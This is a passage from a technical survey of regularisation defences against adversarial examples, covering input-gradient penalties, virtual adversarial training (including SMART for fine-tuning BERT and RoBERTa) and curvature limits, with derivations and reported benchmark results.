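The condition doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the direction, so it covers transfer attacks too. But Finlay and Oberman could only estimate $\omega$ by sampling, and the estimates were sometimes too low. For one penalised network on CIFAR-10, the estimated condition implied errors on at most 55.3% of images at $8/255$, but attacks caused errors on 58.7%.

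Recent theory shows that the link with adversarial training is exact in one limit. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study two-class networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. In their variant of adversarial training, the penalty is the furthest that the network's output can move towards the wrong class within the budget. They prove that as the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow, and the budget and weight decay shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. Where many classifiers share that loss, the networks approach one that minimises the average dual norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity based on the weights. The proof does not cover deep networks or standard adversarial training with cross-entropy, but their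 variant and the standard method gave very similar results in deep networks on CIFAR-10. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) analyses the same two-class regularisation problem using convex analysis.

Measurements on large networks agree with the theory. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared published ImageNet models. The average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient was 3,892 for an ordinarily trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, and 37 for an adversarially trained one. For the adversarially trained model, the norm averaged 11 on images where a PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

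Ross and Doshi-Velez, however, found that adversarial training left gradients about as large as those of an ordinary network. They trained on single FGSM steps of 0.3, a very long step on small images. The loss probably isn't linear over that distance, so a network can learn to resist the step without its loss becoming any flatter at the original input.

### Which gradient to penalise

The gradient of the loss can be small merely because the model is confident. Take a two-class linear model with weight vector $w$ that gives the correct label probability $p$. Its squared input gradient is

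$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2=(1-p)^2\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

With $\|w\|_2=4$ and $p=0.9$, the penalty is 0.16. Doubling every weight and the bias raises $p$ to 0.988 and cuts the penalty to about 0.01, but the boundary between the classes stays where it was and the same changes to the input still fool the model. Halving them raises the penalty to 0.25. Doubling has the opposite effect on inputs that the model gets wrong, raising the penalty from 13 to 62 at $p=0.1$. The penalty therefore constrains a network least when it fits its training set perfectly and with high confidence. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* derives the corresponding result for a linear model with squared error, where the loss-gradient penalty is zero at any exact fit, including one that relies entirely on the feature the penalty was meant to suppress.

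An alternative is to penalise the gradients of the logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. Stack the input gradients of the $K$ logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ as the rows of a matrix $J$, the Jacobian. The loss gradient is one weighted combination of these rows,

$$\nabla_x L=J^\top(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{y}),$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the predicted probabilities and $\mathbf{y}$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The weights all approach zero as the model becomes confident and correct. Jacobian regularisation, which Jakubovitz and Giryes applied to adversarial examples in 2018, penalises all the rows:

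$$\|J\|_F^2=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2 .$$

Confidence doesn't reduce this sum. Calculating it exactly takes one backward pass per logit, or 1,000 for ImageNet. A random estimate takes only one pass, to compute $J^\top v$, where the entries of $v$ are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. On average, $\|J^\top v\|_2^2$ equals $\|J\|_F^2$. *ROAD* (2026) uses this estimate to regularise a critic, a network that scores generated images during the training of an image generator. Its critic has many outputs, and penalising the gradient of their average would miss steep slopes that cancel, as when two outputs have gradients $g$ and $-g$.

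Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried replacing the loss in the gradient penalty with other quantities. One version penalised the gradient of the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform distribution, so it needed no labels. It defended slightly less well against FGSM than double backpropagation and sometimes made training unstable. Penalising the gradient of the entropy of the model's own predictions had no visible effect.

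Structured penalties penalise some directions more than others. According to Finlay and Oberman, Roth and colleagues (2018) measure the gradient in a norm built from the correlation matrix of adversarial perturbations, which penalises steep slopes more in the directions that attacks tend to take. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) concentrates its penalty on the internal dimensions that carry a misleading cue and leaves the network free to respond to the rest.

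Researchers have also applied the penalty beyond classifiers. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into actions. It penalises the squared gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to the observation, up to a fixed ceiling. The ceiling keeps extreme values from dominating training, but the penalty is constant above it and so does nothing to reduce the steepest gradients.

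### Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments

Ross and Doshi-Velez used three datasets of small greyscale images: MNIST digits, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and letters in varied typefaces (notMNIST). All their networks had the same architecture, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. On each dataset they compared an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, a gradient-penalised one, and one with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. They generated adversarial examples against each of the four networks and tested all four on them, so each network faced one white-box attack and three transfer attacks.

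They chose the $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made from validation images and transferred from other models. They considered only values that kept the network at least 97% as accurate on unaltered images, and in practice clean accuracy hardly changed. This procedure favours the penalty somewhat, because they tuned it on the kind of attack they then reported but trained the adversarial-training baseline at a single budget.

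The penalised networks resisted transferred FGSM examples, including those from a targeted version that pushes each image towards the next label, such as a 3 towards a 4. They were much weaker against examples built on themselves, which also fooled every other network. On SVHN, a network with both the penalty and adversarial training did best against white-box attacks and against transfer from ordinary surrogates, but it still failed on examples from a penalised surrogate. The two defences also seem to protect against different things, since on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.4$, examples built on the adversarially trained network fooled that network and the penalised one on largely separate sets of images.

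Defensive distillation shows how misleading a white-box test can be. The distilled network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM then left most MNIST and notMNIST images unchanged. The network therefore looked robust, but it did no better than the undefended network, and often worse, against adversarial examples made using other models.

Too strong a penalty ruined the networks. At the highest values of $\lambda$, accuracy was the same on attacked and unaltered images, as one would expect from a model whose output barely responds to its input. Among milder penalties, the stronger ones made networks take longer to reach high clean accuracy. A theoretical argument in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also suggests that too strong a penalty is harmful. If the Jacobian is zero, only the constant terms can separate the correct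 label from the others, and weight decay limits how large those terms can be.

Compared with ordinary training, each batch took slightly more than twice as long with the penalty and nearly three times as long with one-step adversarial training.

White-box accuracy may make penalised networks look weaker than they are, because an attack can alter a digit so much that it really becomes another digit. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this with 11 people, who each saw 30 altered images and wrote down the most and second-most plausible labels. Every image had fooled the network it was made to attack. The MNIST images came from an attack that changes a few influential pixels at a time, and the SVHN images came from repeated targeted gradient steps.

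| People's answers | Undefended network | Distilled network | Gradient-penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: chose the attacker's label | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| SVHN: chose the attacker's label | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| MNIST: found the mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: found the mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person listed the attacker's label as plausible or could not recognise the image as any digit. By this measure, the penalised network's mistakes were more reasonable than the undefended network's, but the differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard ($p=0.07$ and $0.08$). The study used the label-free penalty instead of double backpropagation, and it left out adversarial training. It gives some reason to think that attacks on penalised networks need to change images in meaningful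 ways, but on MNIST most of the altered images still looked to people like something other than the attacker's label.

### Finite differences and larger networks

Double backpropagation is expensive on large networks because the second pass has to differentiate through the first. Finlay and Oberman replaced it with a measurement of how much the loss rises over a short step. They compute the gradient direction $d=g/\|g\|_2$, treat it as a constant, and use

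$$\|g\|_2^2\;\approx\;\left(\frac{L(x+hd,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\right)^{2}$$

with a small step $h$ of 0.01. The weights now need only an ordinary backward pass through two evaluations of the loss. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they step along the signs of the gradient instead, which gives an estimate of the squared $\ell_1$ norm up to a constant factor. Training ran about 10% faster than with double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Because the loss difference covers a real distance, it also includes some of the effect of curvature.

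The researchers compared the method with seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. To guard against gradient masking, they ran four attacks, including one that used no gradients, on each of 1,000 images and kept the smallest change that succeeded.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
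| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |

Adversarial training at $2/255$ beat both penalised networks on every error measure, so the penalty's advantage here was speed. The network with the strongest penalty was the most robust to $\ell_2$ attacks, which had to change an image by 0.81 on average to fool it, compared with 0.74 for the better adversarially trained network. But the adversarially trained networks were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and that penalised network misclassified 20.3% of unaltered images.

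Finlay and Oberman also trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. They counted an error only when the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses. By this measure, the stronger penalty cut errors at $2/255$ from 90.2% to 52.8%, while clean error rose from 6.9% to 10.3%. At $8/255$ the network still failed on 95.9% of images. Training with the penalty took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without it. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because standard multi-step training would have taken too long.

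### Smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made the penalty nearly competitive with adversarial training on ImageNet by applying it to a network with smooth activation functions. They returned to double backpropagation, used the $\ell_1$ norm without squaring it, and started from a pretrained Swin-B:

$$0.8\,L(x,y)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4}{255}.$$

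The constant $\sigma=0.225$ converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values the network receives. If both weights were 1, this would be exactly the first-order form of adversarial training.

This experiment is the source of the widely quoted comparison of 52% with 56%, which are robust accuracies on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard suite of white-box and query attacks, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $4/255$. The penalised network scored 51.58%, and a network adversarially trained with three PGD steps scored 56.12%. Their clean accuracies were 77.78% and 77.20%, compared with 84.19% for ordinary training. The gap in robust accuracy narrowed to 1.2 points at $2/255$ and 0.4 points at $1/255$, although adversarial training at those smaller budgets might have done better. A penalty weight of 1.4 raised the penalised network's robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered its clean accuracy by about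 1.5 points.

AutoAttack has full access to the model, so these figures measure white-box robustness rather than transfer. An attacker who has only a surrogate will rarely do better, so the penalised network would probably still get at least about half its answers right under a transfer attack of the same size. It is unclear from these figures which of the two networks would resist transfer better. The white-box robustness is much better than Ross and Doshi-Velez found, and the classification task is far harder.

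The compute saving was measured in time per batch. On eight graphics cards, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 seconds with the gradient penalty and 2.94 seconds with three-step adversarial training. The penalty therefore took 63% as long as adversarial training and about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. The ratio of passes through the network is nearly the same, with five for the penalty and eight for adversarial training.

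To find out why earlier attempts had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU units, which have a similar shape but bend gradually. They briefly retrained each version to recover its accuracy, then applied each defence with the same training recipe.

| Activation function | Penalty: clean accuracy | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
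|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

The activation function made little difference to adversarial training but determined whether the gradient penalty worked. Training with the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient, which in a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty that isn't differentiable.

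Work on other kinds of network suggests what goes wrong with ReLU units. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* works through the second backward pass for a ReLU network's score. That calculation treats the on–off pattern of the units as fixed, so the penalty gives no gradient for the biases, even though they help determine where units switch. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) examines networks that learn to solve physical equations, whose training needs the same mixed derivatives. Where the slope jumps, the next derivative should have a spike, but automatic differentiation leaves it out. When the researchers started a ReLU network at the true solution, training moved it to a worse one, while a network with squared ReLU units did as well as one with a smooth activation function. *Shortcut Invariance* uses GELU units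 in its classifier because part of its penalty depends on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

Finlay and Oberman nevertheless gained robustness with ReLU networks. Their finite step may have helped, since the loss at the end of the step reflects any units that switch along the way, but they also used different penalty strengths, so the cause is unclear from the two sets of results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that gradient sizes changed drastically early in training, and that accuracy collapsed even in smooth networks unless they used an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate.

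### Penalising direction instead of size

Robust networks have small input gradients, and these gradients also tend to be larger at edges in the image. The correlation between gradient size and edge strength is about +0.57 in both the gradient-penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B. In the ordinary Swin-B it is −0.44, so the gradient tends to be largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained a network to align the gradient of a likely label's logit with a map of the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.8% clean accuracy. The alignment term may also have reduced gradient size, so the result doesn't prove that direction matters by itself.

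For transfer, the change in the gradient's direction could matter as much as the change in its size. An ordinary surrogate has large gradients where an edge-aligned target tends to have small ones, which limits how closely their gradients can align. A surrogate with the same edge-focused gradients as the target would not have this limitation.

*DeepDefense* (2025) trains the network to align the gradient at each layer with that layer's input features. If the alignment is perfect, a small change perpendicular to the input leaves the loss unchanged to first order. An attacker can still change the loss at the full rate set by the gradient's size by moving along the input itself, which for an image means making it brighter or dimmer. Perturbations from an ordinary surrogate are unlikely to point that way, so the method could in principle block them while leaving the target open to a white-box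 attack.

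## Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) works without labels, unlike the input-gradient penalty, which acts on the gradient of the loss and so needs a correct label for every training input. VAT searches for the small change to each training input that most alters the model's own prediction, then penalises the size of that alteration. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) proposed the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They mainly wanted to train accurate classifiers from few labels, and resistance to attack was a secondary interest.

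### The penalty

Let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels at input $x$, and let $p_y(x)$ be the entry for label $y$. VAT compares two such lists using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y},$$

which is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty at $x$ is the largest divergence within the budget:

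$$R(x)=\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big].$$

Training minimises the average loss on the labelled inputs plus $\alpha$ times the average of $R(x)$ over all inputs, labelled or not. The method is called "virtual" because it uses the model's current prediction in place of the missing label.

Because the maximum covers every change within the budget, a low penalty should limit transfer attacks as well as white-box ones. Pinsker's inequality implies that if $R(x)=\kappa$, no change within the budget can move any label's probability by more than $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, so the predicted label cannot change if its lead over every other label exceeds $\sqrt{2\kappa}$. With $\kappa=0.02$, any lead above 0.2 is enough. But training only estimates the maximum from below, and only at the training inputs, so it does not guarantee this robustness.

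### Finding the worst direction

FGSM finds its direction from one gradient at the original input. That doesn't work here. Write $D(r)$ for the divergence between the predictions at $x$ and $x+r$. It is zero at $r=0$ and never negative, so $r=0$ is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The first term that says anything about direction is the second-order one:

$$D(r)\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top H r .$$

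$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ with respect to $r$ at $r=0$. Its eigenvectors $u_1,u_2,\dots$ are perpendicular unit vectors with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge0$. If $r$ has component $c_i$ along $u_i$, then $r^\top Hr=\sum_i\lambda_i c_i^2$, and the limit on the length of $r$ means that $\sum_i c_i^2\le\varepsilon^2$. The sum $\sum_i\lambda_i c_i^2$ is largest when $r$ has length $\varepsilon$ and lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so $r=\pm\varepsilon u_1$ and the penalty is about $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$.

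For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, $H$ has over nine million entries, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Miyato and colleagues avoid this with power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector $d$, multiplies it by $H$, and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of $d$ along $u_1$ more than any other part, so $d$ turns towards $u_1$. The program never needs $H$ itself, because a small step $\xi$ along $d$ gives the product:

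$$Hd\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)-\nabla_r D(0)}{\xi}\;=\;\frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The second gradient is zero, and rescaling cancels the division by $\xi$, so one ordinary backward pass gives one step of power iteration.

A single step was enough in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the 2017 work reports error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four steps. Miyato and colleagues conclude that $\lambda_1$ must have been much larger than $\lambda_2$, and warn that this may not hold for other data or models. The structure of $H$ also helps. Let $g_y=\nabla_x L(x,y)$ be the input gradient that the loss would have if $y$ were the correct label. Differentiating the KL divergence twice gives

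$$H=\sum_y p_y\,g_y g_y^\top .$$

Since the $g_y$, weighted by $p_y$, sum to zero, a ten-class model has at most nine directions with a positive eigenvalue, however many pixels the image has. The first multiplication removes every component of $d$ outside the span of those directions.

The Hessian in this formula contains only first derivatives of the model, although a Hessian usually measures curvature. For small $\varepsilon$, VAT therefore limits how steeply the predictions change. This property is closer to gradient size than to smoothness in the strict sense, although Miyato and colleagues call it local distributional smoothness. At larger $\varepsilon$, the divergence also reflects some curvature, because it compares predictions at inputs that are farther apart.

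Random noise is much less effective. Averaged over random perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, the divergence is about $\varepsilon^2/(2n)$ times the sum of the eigenvalues, where $n$ is the number of inputs. If a 784-pixel image has only one sensitive direction, noise produces on average 1/784 of the divergence that the worst direction does.

### The training step

For each batch, the program does the following:

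1. It computes the current predictions $p(x)$ and treats them as constants.
2. It draws a random unit vector $d$ for each input.
3. It computes the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)]$ with respect to $r$ at $r=\xi d$, and rescales this gradient to length 1 to get a new $d$. It repeats this step $K$ times.
4. It sets $r=\varepsilon d$ and treats this as a constant too.
5. It adds $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)]$ to the loss on the labelled inputs and updates the weights.

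$r$ depends on the weights, so a full derivative would include that dependence. Miyato and colleagues tried including it in 2015 and found that this part of the derivative was too volatile for effective regularisation. Dropping it also means that the weight update avoids the derivative of an input gradient that caused trouble for double backpropagation in ReLU networks. Their VAT networks used ReLU units or close variants.

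The method has four settings:

- $\varepsilon$ is the distance over which predictions should stay stable. Too large a value forces the model to give the same prediction to images that no longer look natural.
- $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. For small $\varepsilon$ the added term is about $\tfrac12\alpha\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$, so only the product $\alpha\varepsilon^2$ matters. Miyato and colleagues fixed $\alpha=1$ in their benchmark experiments and tuned $\varepsilon$.
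- $\xi$ is the short step used to estimate $Hd$. They set it to $10^{-6}$ in the 2017 experiments.
- $K$ is the number of power steps. An update takes $K+2$ backward passes, so with $K=1$ training costs at most about three times as much as ordinary training.

### A worked example

Take logistic regression with two inputs and weights $w=(3,4)$, so $\|w\|_2=5$. Suppose the model gives one class probability $p=0.9$ at some input, and let $\varepsilon=0.2$. The Hessian is

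$$H=p(1-p)\,ww^\top=0.09\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.81&1.08\\1.08&1.44\end{pmatrix}.$$

Start power iteration from $d=(1,0)$. Multiplying by $H$ gives $(0.81,1.08)$, and rescaling gives $(0.6,0.8)$, which is exactly the direction of $w$. One step is enough because this Hessian has only one positive eigenvalue, $0.09\times25=2.25$. The virtual adversarial change is $r=(0.12,0.16)$, and the penalty is approximately

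$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2=\tfrac12\times0.09\times0.04\times25=0.045 .$$

Starting from $(-1,0)$ would have given $r=(-0.12,-0.16)$. The approximation gives both changes the same penalty, but the exact divergence is 0.059 for the change towards the class boundary, which lowers $p$ to 0.77, and 0.035 for the opposite change, which raises $p$ to 0.96. The random start determines which change the program uses, so some training steps penalise a change that would have made the model more confident.

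No label has entered the calculation so far. Here is how VAT compares with the squared input gradient when the favoured class is the correct one and when it is the wrong one:

| | True class has probability 0.9 | True class has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VAT penalty (approximate) | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Squared input gradient | 0.25 | 20.25 |

The input-gradient penalty is 81 times larger when the prediction is wrong, so a few badly misclassified inputs can dominate it. VAT penalises both cases equally, so it makes a confident wrong answer as stable as a right one. The two penalties are still closely related, since weighting the two squared gradients by the model's own probabilities gives $0.9\times0.25+0.1\times20.25=2.25$, which is the eigenvalue $\lambda_1$.

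The VAT penalty is also harder to lower just by making the model more confident. In this example, doubling the weights and the bias, which doesn't move the class boundary, cuts the squared input gradient for the correct class by 94%. The approximate VAT penalty falls by 46%, to 0.024, but the exact maximum falls by only 14%, from 0.059 to 0.051, because a step of 0.2 now moves the score twice as far.

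### Learning from few labels

Miyato and colleagues illustrated the use of unlabelled data with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the class boundary ran through the clusters of points, where the penalty was high. Training then pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, so each cluster ended up with a single label.

The gains on real images were large for the time. The table below gives error rates on unaltered test images for networks trained with few labelled examples. NORB is a set of photographs of toy objects. The comparison network is an ordinary one in the first three rows. In the last two, it is the same convolutional network trained against random perturbations instead of worst-case ones.

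| Dataset | Labels used | Comparison network | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2015) | 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% |
| SVHN (2015) | 1,000 | 43.21% | 24.63% |
| NORB (2015) | 1,000 | 20.00% | 9.88% |
| SVHN (2017) | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 (2017) | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With a larger network, shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and an extra term that rewards confident predictions, the 2017 errors fell to 3.86% on SVHN and 10.55% on CIFAR-10, both the best published results at the time.

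VAT also helped when every training image had a label. On MNIST it cut the error rate from 1.11% to 0.64%, slightly below the 0.71% achieved by adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget. On CIFAR-10 it cut the error rate from 6.67% to 5.81%.

These accuracy gains came even with budgets as large as an attacker's, though the experiments measured accuracy on unaltered images. The best $\varepsilon$ for fully labelled MNIST was 2.0, which averages about 0.07 per pixel, close to the size at which Szegedy and colleagues first reported transfer. On CIFAR-10 with few labels, Miyato and colleagues judged that the best $\varepsilon$ produced virtual adversarial images close to total corruption.

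### Fine-tuning language models

Words can't be changed slightly, as pixel values can, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the changes to word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) brought this approach to large pretrained language models in *SMART*, a method for fine-tuning them, or training them further, on a particular task. Its penalty adds the KL divergences in both directions and uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget. A second component keeps each update from moving the model's predictions far from their recent values.

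Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, using the 110-million-parameter version of the language model BERT. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a task with about 2,500 training examples in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 85.6%. The larger gain on the smaller task fits their explanation that SMART reduces overfitting.

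The VAT penalty accounts for only part of SMART's gain. On RTE, SMART reached 70.8% without the penalty and 71.2% with the penalty but without the other component, so either component alone gave nearly the whole improvement. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where SMART scored 84.8% without it and 85.4% without the other component.

The budget was $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ for each number in an embedding. Replacing a word moves the embedding much further than that, so the penalty does not directly train the model to withstand word substitutions. It mainly reduces the slope of the predictions at the training inputs, but the predictions can still change a lot farther away if the model curves in between. The accuracy gains therefore show that a very local penalty can prevent overfitting, but not that a model can become robust to realistic attacks on text without losing accuracy.

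As evidence of robustness, Jiang and colleagues reported results on ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. SMART raised the test accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, from 53.7% to 57.1%. Most of the gain came from the last of ANLI's three rounds, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%. In the first round, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%. The training data included other ANLI examples, so the models had already seen similar adversarial pairs.

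*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) introduced ALUM, which applies virtual adversarial training (VAT) during pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness for BERT and RoBERTa, with further gains when adversarial fine-tuning followed adversarial pretraining. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) classifies ALUM as a VAT-based defence, along with a token-aware version of VAT and a method that perturbs only the examples the model gets wrong.

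### Tests against transferred examples

There appear to be only two direct tests of VAT or a close variant against examples built on another model. One favoured VAT but used a weak kind of attack, and the other gave mixed results.

Miyato and colleagues ran the first test of virtual adversarial training (VAT) against transferred examples in 2017. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with VAT and one without, built virtual adversarial examples on each, and tested both networks on both sets. At perturbation sizes around 1, where people could still just about recognise the pictures, the VAT network misclassified far fewer of the examples built on the other network than the other network did. At much larger sizes, the VAT network changed its answers more often, which Miyato and colleagues considered more natural because the pictures had lost their content.

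This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of a defence. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for attacks and defences, notes that virtual adversarial changes are meant to smooth a model in training, not to cause misclassification. Such a change can even push an input away from the boundary, as in the worked example. An attacker who knew the correct labels would choose more effective changes. The experiment also involved only one pair of networks. Both were trained on whitened images, in which a linear transformation removes the correlations between pixels, so the perturbation sizes probably cannot be compared with the usual limits on changes to pixel values.

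The second test concerns SMART. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, an attacked version of five GLUE tasks. For the word-level attacks, which insert typos or swap words for similar ones, they used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models as surrogates. They kept only examples that fooled all three and for which at least four of five human annotators agreed on the correct label. They then added distracting text and human-written examples, which involved no surrogate. The target models were larger BERT and RoBERTa models, fine-tuned from different random seeds than the surrogates.

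The scores below are averages over tasks. The last column leaves out RTE, which supplied only 304 of the 4,978 adversarial examples but counts for a fifth of the average.

| Target | Clean GLUE score | Adversarial GLUE score | Adversarial score without RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 | 28.3 |

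SMART raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. RoBERTa's gain came entirely from RTE, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 70.4%, and its average on the other four tasks fell slightly.

The word-level attacks are the closest match to a transfer attack. Averaged over their five kinds, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 62.0% for RoBERTa and fell from 39.8% to 39.0% for BERT. Much of the RoBERTa gain may again come from RTE, since these figures also average over tasks. Most of BERT's overall drop in accuracy came from the distracting and human-written examples.

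The RoBERTa gain looks even weaker because Wang and colleagues selected word-level examples that had already fooled ordinary RoBERTa models. This puts an ordinary RoBERTa target at a disadvantage compared with any version trained differently. SMART's second component may also have contributed to the gain. The choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the defence, since DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, scored 60.9 with no robust training.

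*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) argues that robustness to direct attacks depends on how smooth a classifier is around natural images, which can be estimated from unlabelled images. That supports the principle behind VAT. But when *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added a VAT-like term on unlabelled images to adversarial training, robust accuracy under a white-box attack improved only slightly. A simpler method, which labelled the extra images with an ordinary classifier and kept those labels fixed during adversarial training, did much better. The comparison suggests that fixed labels matter, even if they are imperfect. In VAT, the model must keep its own prediction stable, and that prediction shifts during training.

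### Current uses

Recent work uses VAT much as Miyato and colleagues first intended, to learn from inputs without labels. A common application is domain adaptation, where a model has labelled data from one setting and must work in another. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) describes a method that uses virtual adversarial changes to help choose a few images from the new setting for people to label. In *CPDA*, Ott and Mutschler (2026) train classifiers for sensor recordings and other time series, which can vary between users and devices. Their method predicts labels for the new recordings during training, and a VAT term on those recordings helps keep the predictions stable.

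Among defences, TRADES, a form of adversarial training, combines a similar KL term with the correct labels.

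## Limiting curvature and overall sensitivity

The input-gradient penalty acts on the slope of the loss at each training input, and virtual adversarial training with a small $\varepsilon$ does much the same for the model's predictions. The slope a little way off can be very different. Take a two-class model with a single number as its input, and let $r\ge 0$ be the distance from a training input. Here are two possible losses for the correct label:

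$$\ell_A(r)=0.1+50r^2,\qquad \ell_B(r)=0.1+r .$$

The model answers wrongly once the loss exceeds $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, because the correct label then has a probability below one half. At $r=0$, $\ell_A$ is flat and incurs no gradient penalty, while $\ell_B$ has a slope of 1 and incurs one. But the slope of $\ell_A$ reaches 10 at $r=0.1$, and a step of 0.11 causes an error, compared with 0.59 for $\ell_B$. Choosing by the penalty alone would therefore favour $\ell_A$, even though the step needed to fool it is less than a fifth as long.

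A white-box test could miss the problem. FGSM on the model with loss $\ell_A$ finds a gradient of zero, so it leaves the input unchanged. A transfer attacker succeeds by taking the direction from a surrogate, whose gradient at that input is probably not zero.

### Comparing gradients at two nearby points

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how slope and curvature together determine the distance to an error. They approximate the loss around an input by a quadratic. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu>0$ the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $c$ the rise in loss needed for an error. Any change that causes an error then has an $\ell_2$ length of at least

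$$\frac{\sqrt{\|g\|_2^2+2\nu c}-\|g\|_2}{\nu}.$$

If training has reduced $g$ to zero, this distance is $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, and only lower curvature or a larger $c$ can increase it. For $\ell_A$, with $\nu=100$ and $c=0.59$, it is 0.11, as above. The limit applies to changes in every direction, but only where the quadratic approximation holds.

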